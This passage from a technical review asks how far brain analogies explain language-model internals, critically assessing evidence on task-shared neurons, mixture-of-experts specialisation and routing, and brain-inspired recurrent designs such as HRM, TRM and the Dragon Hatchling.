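For the top 0.1 per cent, p is 0.001 and the result is 0.05 per cent. Han and colleagues rescaled the overlaps for one diagram, but their published averages use the raw values, so the comparison is fair. They also published averages for three other cutoffs.

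| Model neurons kept per task | Expected by chance | Between domains | Within domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 0.05% | 0.025% | 2.4% (96 times chance) | 12.8% (512 times) |
| Top 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% (60 times) | 12.9% (258 times) |
| Top 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% (9 times) | 9.8% (20 times) |
| Top 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% (4 times) | 14.1% (5.5 times) |

These multiples are too high, because a random set is spread evenly over the layers, whereas the real sets are mostly in the middle and later ones. Suppose all the selected model neurons were in a quarter of the layers. Each set would then contain 0.4 per cent of the model neurons in those layers, and two random sets drawn from the same layers would overlap by 0.2 per cent. The overlap of 3.0 per cent between domains would be 15 times chance instead of 60, and the 12.9 per cent within domains would be 64 times chance instead of 258. Any uneven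 spread that the two tasks share raises the baseline in this way. The baseline would be higher still if it also matched how strongly each model neuron affects the output in general, since some may influence almost any answer.

The same data support describing the model both as sharing neurons between tasks and as modular. Two tasks from different domains have far more of their top model neurons in common than random sets would, but far fewer than two tasks from the same domain do. The ablations are more informative than either label because they test whether the shared neurons matter. Disrupting one task's top model neurons did little harm in other domains, so the top neurons that domains share have a small effect on answers in those domains.

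Riemenschneider and Frank's percentages need converting before they can be compared with Han and colleagues'. Riemenschneider and Frank divided the number of shared model neurons by 500, the size of one set, while Han and colleagues divided by the number of distinct model neurons across both sets. On the second scale, one-sixth becomes 83 / 917, or 9 per cent. Two languages expressing the same concept would then fall between Han and colleagues' figures for different domains and for the same domain. The comparison is still rough, because one study chose model neurons by their response and the other by their effect.

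### What the brain adds to a direct measurement

Once researchers have changed a Chinese text by adding a direction derived from English words to a model, the monkey experiments add almost nothing to the evidence about that model. The direction would still change the text even if Tafazoli and colleagues were wrong about the prefrontal cortex.

The analogy with biological neurons is probably no more useful for models that outsiders cannot examine, such as those whose companies keep the weights private. Another transformer is a much closer comparison than a monkey's prefrontal cortex, but even one transformer, such as Llama, can be a poor guide to another, such as Qwen. In Onami and colleagues' study, the share of top units common to all seven tasks ranged from none to 37 per cent across models.

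A better argument for the analogy is that neuroscientists have had to solve the same experimental problems. Many cells respond to mixtures of things, so neuroscientists learned to look for patterns across a population, and to train a classifier on one task and test it on another. The design of the monkey experiment is particularly useful because the middle task shares its judgement with one of the other two tasks and its answers with the other. Han and colleagues' study did not separate the kind of problem from the form of the answer in this way.

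A version for transformers could use restaurant and film reviews. In the first task the model would say whether a review is about food or film, answering "A" or "B". In the other two it would say whether the review is favourable, answering "A" or "B" in one and "1" or "2" in the other. A researcher could find the direction for "favourable" in the task with numbers and push activity along it in the task that asks the same question with letters. If the answer switches between "A" and "B", the two tasks share a representation of the judgement, not just of the answer. This experiment would show whether the model uses the shared representation, whereas the classifiers in the monkey experiment could show only that the colour pattern was present in both tasks.

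## Sparse activation and specialised experts

A standard transformer uses every model neuron for every token, whereas a mixture of experts runs only a few of the sub-networks in each feed-forward layer. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, made the best-known argument for this kind of design by analogy with the brain in 2021, when he proposed a system called Pathways.

### The Pathways proposal

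In Google's *Introducing Pathways*, Dean criticised the models of the time for doing only one task, taking in only one kind of data and using their whole network for every input. On each point, he contrasted them with people or brains.

Engineers usually trained a new model starting from random numbers, which Dean compared to forgetting how to balance and leap every time you learn a new skill such as jumping rope. He wanted a single model to combine its existing skills, "a bit closer to the way the mammalian brain generalizes across tasks". For instance, learning to estimate the height of land from aerial images might help it predict where floodwater will flow.

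People also use several senses. Dean wanted the word "leopard", written or spoken, and footage of the animal to produce "the same response" inside a model.

Finally, he pointed out that the brain has specialised parts and uses only the relevant ones. It has close to a hundred billion cells, he wrote, but you need only a small fraction of them to read a sentence. A model could likewise learn "how to route tasks through the most relevant parts".

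Taking design ideas from the brain needs no justification here. But Dean also predicted what would happen inside the model, and researchers can test those predictions.

| Appeal to brains or people | Claim about the model | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mammals combine skills | Learning one task helps with another because both use some of the same parts | Disabling the parts that the old task trained removes the head start on the new one |
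| People connect a word, a sound and a sight | The model represents a leopard in the same way in all three | A direction taken from the word changes what the model reports about a picture |
| Brains use only the specialised parts they need | Different tasks need different parts, and the model selects the best ones | Disabling one task's parts harms that task far more than others, and no other selection would have worked better |

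### How a mixture of experts works

Each sub-network in the layer is called an expert, although the name doesn't imply that it knows a subject. A small matrix, the router, gives every expert a score for each token. For a token with residual stream x, the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The Mixtral model (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*) computes the weights gᵢ by applying softmax to the k highest scores, so the weights add up to one.

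Suppose x is (2, 1), there are four experts, and k is 2. The router scores each expert by taking the dot product of x and that expert's router weights.

| Expert | Router weights | Score | gᵢ | Expert's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.73 | (1, 2) |
| B | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | Not calculated |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 | (3, −2) |
| D | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | Not calculated |

The output is 0.73 × (1, 2) + 0.27 × (3, −2) = (1.54, 0.92), which the layer adds to the stream. The next block routes the token again, using its own router and experts.

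This differs from Dean's picture in two ways. The router chooses experts for each token rather than each task, so two words in the same sum can go to different experts. And k is usually fixed, so a comma gets as much computation as a token in the hardest step of a proof. Dean objected that dense models use the whole network "regardless of whether it's very simple or really complicated", but a standard mixture of experts doesn't adjust how much of the network it uses to the difficulty either.

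The engineering case for the design doesn't depend on an analogy with the brain. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) starts from the fact that a network's number of parameters limits how much information it can absorb. Running only part of the network for each example lets that number grow without a matching rise in computation. Using layers with up to thousands of experts, the researchers increased capacity more than 1,000-fold with only minor losses in efficiency, and beat the best models of the time at language modelling and translation. Their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, had its expert layers between recurrent layers, so it wasn't a transformer.

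Each layer of Mixtral has eight experts but runs only two for each token, so the model uses only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token. This saves computation but not memory, because the computer has to store all the experts. Google reported that two of its sparse models used less than a tenth of the energy expected of dense models of similar size. These savings come from running fewer experts, and would be the same even if no expert specialised in anything a person could name.

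### Why load balancing can scatter a subject

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest poorly trained. Engineers often also place experts on different processors, so an overloaded expert keeps the others waiting. A common remedy is to add a penalty during training:

L = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and an even load, L is 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If every token goes to one expert with probability 1, L is 4.

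The effect on specialisation depends on which tokens the penalty covers. If it covers a single medical article, the router has to spread that article over all four experts, so none of them can specialise in medicine. If it covers a batch with equal amounts of medicine, law, cookery and football, the router can give each subject its own expert and still have a perfectly even load.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues at Amazon measured this conflict in *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026). They trained small transformers with one layer of 32 experts on Wikipedia articles in eight languages, chosen mostly for their different scripts, and compared 98 ways of balancing the load. When they balanced over one sequence of text at a time, experts could specialise by language only if the load was very uneven. Balancing over more sequences greatly reduced the conflict, while the choice of balancing method made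 little difference.

They also imposed specialisation by reserving four experts for each language. The models predicted text worst when this rule applied to every token. They did best, and better than with any learned router, when the rule applied only to the half of the tokens that were easiest to link to one language. The router could then send the other tokens, such as digits and punctuation, to any expert. Strict separation was therefore worse than a mixture of separation and sharing, even for languages as distinct as Thai and Hebrew.

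Experts can fail to match tasks even without load balancing. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), the network spread each task across experts when trained without a balancing penalty. Each task went mostly to its own expert only when the training objective included a term that rewarded this, and accuracy was about the same with or without that term.

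### What experts respond to

Jiang and colleagues looked for Mixtral experts that specialised in subjects such as biology or philosophy. In the first, middle and last layers, the share of tokens sent to each expert was very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. Only a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly. The router responded more clearly to the form of the text, for example by sending the indentation in computer code to the same experts. In the middle layer, neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert 24 to 28 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance.

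Mixtral's few, large experts may have been too coarse to show much specialisation. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, studied newer models with up to 128 experts per layer and concluded that experts specialise in operations narrower than a subject. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, and another completes chemical names with endings such as "-ine". They found these roles by collecting the 20 texts in which an expert added the largest vectors to the stream and asking Google's Gemini 3 Flash to describe what the expert does. Gemini then used the description to separate ten new texts in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. (F1 combines the share of the active texts that Gemini finds with the share of its choices that are correct.)

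Herbst and colleagues then wrote sentences to trigger particular experts in OLMoE, an openly released model. In "the elephant in the room", for example, an expert on set phrases should be active at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the target expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so this result shows little more than that the router chose the expert. The control is better evidence, because on sentences written for other experts, the router left the target expert out 80 per cent of the time.

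Their numerical argument for narrow roles is weaker. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10, which they took as a sign that experts don't specialise in broad subjects. However, merging groups can only hide differences, so finer groups will tend to give a higher score whether the experts are broad or narrow specialists.

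In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that most experts have many unrelated specialities. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 directions that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, had a language model describe each direction, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. They reasoned that if an expert covered one subject, its 20 directions would all be in the same group. Twenty random directions would fall into about 16.6 groups. The experts' directions fell into an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. One expert was active for both "spices and herbs" and instructions in the C programming language.

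Lasy and colleagues compare this to superposition, because subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without much interference. Their results show that experts are mixed, but requiring one group per expert is too strict a test of specialisation by subject. With 50 groups, an expert devoted entirely to medicine could have directions for anatomy, diseases and surgery in three different groups.

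They also tested descriptions produced by Herbst and colleagues' method on a more realistic sample, in which the expert was active in only 15 per cent of the texts. The average F1 was 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, while their own, longer descriptions scored 0.49 and 0.60. Part of the drop from 0.8 comes from the sample, because answering "active" every time scores 0.67 when the expert is active in half the texts but only 0.26 when it is active in 15 per cent.

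*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found more coherent experts in a model with 128 per layer. In a sample of the directions most closely tied to one expert, 86.7 per cent of the descriptions concerned the programming language Java. Other experts specialised in geometry or system administration, and 28 covered different areas of computing. The number of experts may explain part of the disagreement, because gpt-oss-20b has only 32 per layer and OLMoE 64, so each expert covers more.

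### Specialisation across expert boundaries

An expert contains hundreds or thousands of model neurons, which needn't all have the same speciality. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, therefore ranked model neurons instead of experts. Their score for model neuron j in expert i is

I = √(Σ [gᵢ aⱼ]²) × ‖wⱼ‖

Here aⱼ is the activation of model neuron j, wⱼ is the vector the neuron adds to the stream when its activation is 1, and the sum covers every token in a collection of texts. The score measures how much the neuron adds to the stream, but not whether this affects the model's answer.

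One study used six models and texts on chat, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese, and kept the top 6.25 per cent of model neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. When two samples had similar content but one used multiple-choice questions and the other free text, the overlap averaged only 35 per cent, so some of what looks like specialisation by subject may be specialisation by format.

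Zhou and colleagues found that 13 to 23 per cent of the experts contained 66 to 83 per cent of the model neurons that were in the top set for only one domain. The router also chose these experts more often for text from that domain than for text from other domains, by 4 to 26 percentage points. An expert can thus be associated with medicine while also containing model neurons for code, which would explain why some researchers find experts for particular subjects and others find no clear boundaries.

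Pruning experiments on Qwen3-30B show that it matters which model neurons are kept. Researchers permanently removed half of the neurons in the model's experts. When they used texts from 11 domains to choose which neurons to keep, the pruned model solved 4 per cent of the problems on one programming test. When they used texts from only the five domains that involve writing out an answer, it solved 67 per cent.

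### Disabling whole experts

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether groups of experts are necessary for particular abilities. They used Cohere's Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, of which it uses eight at a time. Before the test, they used the router's choices to pick a group of 16 experts for each of six abilities: mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Then, one group at a time, they stopped the router from choosing those experts. A group counted as a module only if blocking it harmed its own ability more than blocking random groups of 16 did, and harmed any other ability at most a third as much.

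Only the Arabic group passed after allowing for margins of error. Disabling it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49 and had a much smaller effect on other languages. Disabling the Spanish group also harmed the model's performance on Arabic. Disabling the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on general reasoning, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions. Arabic is also an easy case because a router can identify its script from the tokens alone.

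The method may have missed some specialisation. Salomone and colleagues appear to have disabled experts with the same 16 numbers in all 32 layers. The numbering within each layer is arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer has no special connection with expert 30 in the next. A group chosen separately in each layer might have shown specialisation.

Even where experts are specialised, the router doesn't always choose the best ones. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to reasoning problems and compared the router's choice of experts for each token with other sets of the same size. In all four models they tested, the router chose well when the model was confident about the next token. On the uncertain tokens that decide hard problems, its ranking of experts was uninformative, and other sets of experts in the same model would have made the correct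 token more likely. The router has little chance to learn to choose these sets, because training measures the error only for the experts it chose.

### Experts trained to match brain networks

The four researchers who looked for a "language network" in ordinary language models later helped build a model with one. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues copied every block of a trained language model four times and assigned each copy, or expert, to a brain network (*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, 2025). The language expert corresponds to the language network, the logic expert to the multiple-demand network, the social expert to the theory-of-mind network, and the "world" expert to the default mode network, which is active when people remember, daydream or follow a long story. A router sends each token to one expert. Each expert has its own attention layer, unlike in a normal mixture of experts.

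The experts' specialisation came from labelled examples. AlKhamissi and colleagues collected 3,055 problems with worked answers and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assign each sentence of the answers to one of the four experts. They trained each expert on the sentences assigned to it, then froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary instructions without labels.

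The division persisted through this last stage, although the training didn't require it. Removing the logic expert sharply lowered mathematics scores, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. The router also sent most tokens to the language expert in early layers and to the other experts in later layers. The labels didn't specify this order, so it is a more interesting result than the division itself.

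The gains in performance are modest. These are average scores on four tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, for models trained on the same data:

| Starting model | Ordinary model | Four copies, no assigned roles | Four copies matched to brain networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4% | 22.2% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.3% | 37.8% | 39.4% |

Assigning roles improved the model with four copies, but the ordinary model still did slightly better. The main benefit was control, since researchers can change the style of an answer by switching experts off. It is also unclear whether basing the roles on the brain helped. A fair test would use the same procedure with four experts for, say, law, sport, cookery and history. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest their method would work for any meaningful division.

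The model's experts resemble brain networks because the researchers chose the networks, labelled the sentences and trained the experts to match, although EPFL announced it as a model that "thinks like we do". Had they labelled sentences by length, the router might have learned to sort by length. The model is therefore not evidence that transformers develop such a division on their own, as Han and colleagues claim dense models do. If anything, the division needs a lot of help, since when the researchers copied only the feed-forward layers, as in a standard mixture of experts, the same training produced the intended experts in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but not in the 3-billion one.

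### Judging the Pathways claims

Dean was right that a single model could learn a great many tasks, since current language models do. The research on experts hardly addresses whether they do this by reusing parts, as he thought mammals do. None of these studies trained a model on one task and then disabled the parts involved to see whether a second task became harder to learn. His hope for shared skills is also in tension with his hope for specialised parts, because an expert that handles only aerial images can't help with floods. Falke and colleagues' best router, which reserved experts for some tokens and shared them for the rest, suggests that a good design needs to balance the two.

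CLIP's Spider-Man neuron and the semantic-hub experiment with coloured pictures suggest that a weaker form of the leopard claim holds. But most concepts have no such neuron, and a model's activity for a word and a picture is similar, not "the same response". This evidence doesn't depend on experts, so it is no argument for sparse models in particular.

Sparse models use only some of their parts for each token by design, which saves computation. Their experts do specialise, but mostly in scripts, formats and small operations, and the specialisation is often between model neurons within an expert rather than between experts. The idea that the model finds the most relevant parts for a task is the least secure, because routing is worst on the tokens that matter most in hard problems. No mathematics expert or biology expert has been found in Mixtral, though a comparison with the brain's specialised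 regions would lead someone to expect both.

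## Testing brain-inspired recurrence and layout in architectures

Researchers can test whether a feature borrowed from brains helps a model without settling any question about brains. They train the model with and without the feature and compare the scores, keeping everything else the same, including the number of weights, the training data, the amount of computation and the effort spent on choosing good settings. Deleting a part usually makes a model smaller, so a fair test replaces it with an ordinary part of the same size.

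This experiment can give a different result from ablating activity in a trained model, because a trained model may depend on a part that the same design would not need if trained without it. Something like this happened with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published in June 2025 and whose components several groups have since analyzed.

### A slow module and a fast one

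A standard transformer applies a fixed number of layers before it produces each token, which is too few steps for some problems unless the model writes out its reasoning. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the brain avoids this limit with feedback loops and with areas that work at different speeds. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods and guide faster, lower areas. The paper cites slow theta rhythms (4 to 8 cycles per second) and fast gamma rhythms (30 to 100).

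HRM has two modules, each a four-layer transformer with its own state. If x is the puzzle, the fast module updates its state T times,

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

and then the slow module updates its state once:

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

After N rounds of this, the model reads its answer from z_H. An outer loop then feeds both states back in and repeats the process up to 16 times so the model can refine its answer. During training, the model gets a correction after every pass through the outer loop and also learns a signal for when to stop.

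The slow module is supposed to plan while the fast one works out the details, but nothing in the training assigns these roles. The modules have the same internal design, but the slow one runs less often, only the fast one receives the puzzle directly, and only the slow one supplies the answer. In the main experiments, T and N were both 2, so the slow module ran half as often as the fast one, whereas gamma rhythms are roughly 4 to 25 times as fast as theta rhythms. Wang and colleagues note that their modules don't correspond to particular brain rhythms.

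HRM has only 27 million weights, and it learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. It solved 55 per cent of very hard Sudokus and found the shortest path in 74.5 per cent of large mazes. On the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 40.3 per cent. Each ARC task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. A transformer of the same size that answered in one pass scored zero on the Sudokus and mazes and 21 per cent on ARC. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slow and fast modules, because HRM also had the outer loop.

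### The comparison with mouse cortex

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM's internal activity with recordings from mice. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a system's activity varies along:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. If activity varies equally along four directions, PR is 4² / 4 = 4. If the four amounts are 97, 1, 1 and 1, PR is 100² / 9,412, or about 1.06, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

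In mouse cortex, the participation ratio (PR) is higher in areas that combine many kinds of information than in sensory areas. After the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) was trained on Sudoku, its slow module had a PR of 90.0 and its fast module had a PR of 30.2. In a copy with random weights, the values were 40.8 and 42.1. Wang and colleagues write that the trained model's ratio of slow to fast PR, 2.98, "closely matches" the ratio of 2.25 in mouse cortex.

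The random copy shows that the difference comes from training. But 2.98 is a third larger than 2.25, and Wang and colleagues don't specify what ratio would have counted as a mismatch. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and that nobody has tested whether HRM needs the difference to solve puzzles.

A more mundane explanation is also possible. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, points out that z_H is the model's current answer and can be decoded into a Sudoku grid, while z_L cannot. Different Sudokus have different solutions, so a state that stores the solution should vary along many directions, and along more of them as the number of puzzles grows. z_H behaved this way when Wang and colleagues went from 10 puzzles to 100. If this explanation is right, the ratio should change on a task where the fast module holds more of the solution. Mazes may be such a task, but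 Wang and colleagues measured PR only on Sudoku.

### What ARC Prize found when it replaced the modules

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC benchmarks, tested HRM in August 2025. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives a score of 32 per cent on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, against 41 per cent on the public ones. ARC Prize called this impressive for such a small model. HRM scored 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

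Its researchers then replaced both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the system unchanged. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM's score, and it matched HRM when both made a single pass through the outer loop.

ARC Prize attaches two caveats to this result, and both suggest that the 5-point lead overstates the hierarchy's benefit. HRM used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of its lead. HRM's designers had also chosen the training settings for HRM, and nobody had adjusted them for the transformer.

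The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. Training the model to refine its answers apparently improved its first answer.

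In a similar test, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*) removed the slow module and doubled the fast one from four layers to eight, keeping the total number of layers the same. Their version did as well as the original or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

### How much HRM learns from other tasks

ARC Prize also tested how much HRM benefits from transfer between tasks. HRM's training set for ARC contained example pairs from 960 tasks: the 400 test tasks (without the answers it had to predict), 400 training tasks and 160 from a related benchmark. When ARC Prize trained it on the 400 test tasks alone, its score fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. ARC Prize concluded that transfer has limited benefits and that HRM mostly learns each test task from that task's own examples.

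As ARC Prize acknowledges, the 400 remaining tasks could still help each other. A stricter experiment would train a separate model for each task. ARC Prize didn't have time to run it but guessed that the score would be about 21 per cent, the result of an earlier system that works this way. If that guess is right, learning from other tasks accounts for 20 of HRM's 41 points, or about half its score, which is too much to call limited. We still wouldn't know whether the model reuses a representation of a rule across tasks or just becomes more familiar with coloured grids in general.

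The way HRM receives a task also restricts transfer. When it has to answer, it gets one grid and an identification number for the task, but not the task's example pairs. It learns what each number means during training, so it can't attempt a task whose number is new to it. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examined a later model with the same limitation. The model scored 40 per cent on its first attempt with the right numbers and zero with blank or wrong ones.

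HRM's designers told ARC Prize that they had tried showing the model the example pairs instead of the numbers. This worked well on larger collections of ARC-like puzzles, but the numbers worked much better on ARC itself, which has few examples. This comparison tested only the numbers, so the question about the slow and fast modules remains open. According to Fortune (2025), Sapient's founders believed in November 2025 that HRM could surpass transformers entirely, though both of its modules are transformers. The designers have kept those modules, and *HRM-Text* (2026) applies the two-speed design to language.

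### The Tiny Recursive Model

In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau, then at Samsung, published a simpler version of HRM without any biological argument. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, uses a single two-layer network in place of HRM's two modules. It keeps two states, which Jolicoeur-Martineau calls the current answer, y, and the reasoning so far, z. The network updates z six times using the puzzle, y and z, then updates y once using only y and z.

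| Model | Weights | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

The ARC scores are for the public tasks. A variant of TRM that replaces attention with a fixed mixing of the grid's cells reached 87.4 per cent on Sudoku but solved none of the mazes.

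TRM differs from HRM in many ways, so these scores alone can't show that the two modules were a mistake. Jolicoeur-Martineau therefore changed one thing at a time in the variant without attention and tested each version on Sudoku.

| Version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One network, two states | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortcut for calculating corrections | 56.5% |

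Using separate networks for the two jobs made the model slightly worse, even though this doubled its weights. Two states worked better than one, so HRM was right to have two, but a model can benefit from keeping its draft answer separate from its intermediate reasoning without having anything like a cortical hierarchy. TRM still updates one state more often than the other, but it drops the second network and the biological explanation.

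The shortcut made by far the largest difference. To train a network with loops, engineers usually trace the error back through every step, which takes a lot of memory and which, as Wang and colleagues point out, a brain is unlikely to do. HRM instead calculates corrections from only the last update of each module. This is a reasonable approximation if the state has settled by then and its final value depends little on the one before. For example, suppose that a state z follows the rule

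z ← Jz + θ

where θ is a weight that training can adjust. The state settles at θ / (1 − J). If J is 0.5, raising θ by 0.1 raises the final state by 0.2, but someone who looked only at the last step would calculate 0.1. If J is 0.9, the true effect is 1.0 and the shortcut still gives 0.1.

Jolicoeur-Martineau observed that HRM's states are still changing when the shortcut assumes they have settled. Tracing the error through a full cycle of seven updates instead raised TRM's accuracy by 31 points, so the more brain-like shortcut saved memory but reduced accuracy. Ge and colleagues also doubt that the shortcut makes HRM very brain-like. Image generators known as diffusion models avoid tracing errors through time in much the same way, and the four layers in each HRM module still need corrections passed back from later layers to earlier ones.

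The loop seems to matter more than the type of layer inside it. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (Wang and Reid, 2026) replaced TRM's transformer layers with a mixture of attention and Mamba-2, a type of layer that processes a sequence step by step. With almost the same number of weights, the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 43.9 to 45.9 per cent, a difference of about eight puzzles. The hybrid did worse on Sudoku (66.5 against 72.2 per cent), but it still solved many puzzles that a one-pass transformer fails to solve.

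### What the two states do

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with several transformers on Sudoku. The transformers with a loop and a single state did about as well as HRM, and one solved slightly more puzzles. Those without a loop got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong.

They then set the trained HRM's slow state to zero at every step, which reduced the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points. Doing the same to the fast state had a similar effect. The trained HRM therefore depends on both states, even though a model trained with only one can match it. Someone who had only ablated the trained HRM might have concluded that reasoning requires two levels.

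The roles of the states also depended on the puzzle. On Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points when Rodrigues and Kang froze it early on, but freezing the fast state made almost no difference. They also copied states from one maze into another. From the fourth step on, replacing the fast state ruined between 43 and 56 per cent of the paths, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the last step, when the model reads out its answer. A fixed division into planner and worker doesn't fit both results. In TRM, one network makes both kinds of update (*Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, 2026), so any difference between them must come from the inputs and the state.

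Probe results were again misleading about what HRM uses. Probes could detect broken Sudoku rules from either state with about 88 per cent accuracy, but when Rodrigues and Kang removed the directions the probes used, HRM did no worse than when they removed random directions.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM, which can solve extremely hard Sudokus, sometimes fails on a grid with one empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it kept a correct answer only about 75 per cent of the time and otherwise changed it to a wrong one. This is direct evidence against the assumption behind the training shortcut, that the state stops changing once the model has found the solution. Adding easier copies of the training puzzles fixed the problem.

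Ren and Liu also followed HRM through individual puzzles. Its error usually stayed flat for many steps and then dropped to zero almost at once, or never reached zero. They call this guessing, because the model's state settles in one place, which may be wrong, and sometimes jumps to another. Rodrigues and Kang describe gradual refinement. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the jumps come at different steps in different puzzles, so the average error over many puzzles falls smoothly.

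If the models guess, more guesses should help. Ren and Liu raised HRM's Sudoku score from 55.0 to 96.9 per cent by training on the easier copies and combining answers from altered versions of each puzzle and from several saved versions of the model. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) added random noise to TRM's state, ran it many times and used the model's estimate of its correctness to choose between the answers. This raised TRM's score from 87.3 to 98.8 per cent without retraining. On one puzzle that TRM had failed, 8 of 100 noisy runs escaped the wrong answer. Both improvements came from observing how the models fail and required no theory of the cortex.

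### The Dragon Hatchling

The Dragon Hatchling, or BDH, is a language model from the company Pathway. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) present it as the missing link between the transformer and models of the brain. They describe it as a network of units that influence only the units they connect to, some by exciting them and others by inhibiting them. It stores its memory of the current text in connections that change as it reads.

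The basic idea takes two rules. If X(i) is how active unit i is and σ(i, j) is the strength of its connection to unit j, then

- unit j receives X(i) × σ(i, j);
- when activity Y(i) in unit i comes just before activity X(j) in unit j, σ(i, j) grows by Y(i) × X(j).

The second rule is Hebbian learning. Suppose one unit stands for rain and another for wet streets. If a text activates them at strengths 0.8 and 0.5, the connection between them grows by their product, 0.4. If a later mention of rain activates the first unit at strength 1, that unit sends 0.4 to the wet-streets unit. The sum of many such changes is close to attention without softmax, the calculation that Whittington and colleagues found in a model of the hippocampus.

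Kosowski and colleagues trained a version of BDH adapted to graphics processors, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights. They report that it rivals GPT-2-style transformers on language and translation with the same number of weights and the same training data. They also report that few of its units are active at a time, that the units form communities, and that particular connections strengthen whenever the text mentions a particular concept.

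Matching GPT-2's performance shows that one can build a competent language model this way, though the result is modest because GPT-2's design dates from 2019. Equal performance can't show which of BDH's brain-like features helps, because BDH differs from GPT-2 in its attention, activity and wiring all at once. Finding out would require removing the features separately, for instance by training BDH with connections that stay fixed while it reads, or by letting its units take negative values. Comparing BDH with other models that drop softmax and make no claim to resemble a brain would also be useful.

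The finding about connections partly follows from the Hebbian rule, since a connection between two units that respond to currencies has to strengthen when a text mentions currencies. To test whether BDH uses that connection, a researcher could keep only that connection from changing and check whether the model can no longer track the currency but can still track other things in the text.

Kosowski and colleagues want a brain-like model because they hope it will keep reasoning reliably on tasks longer than any it was trained on, as they think people do and transformers often don't. This is the claim most worth testing, and the test needs no brain data. One could train BDH and a transformer on short problems and test both on longer ones.

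### Giving a model a layout

In the brain, cells that respond to similar things are often close together. Topographic language models give a transformer's units positions, which they normally lack. TopoLM (2025), the best-known example, places the units of each layer on a two-dimensional grid and trains the model to reduce

L = L_prediction + α L_spatial

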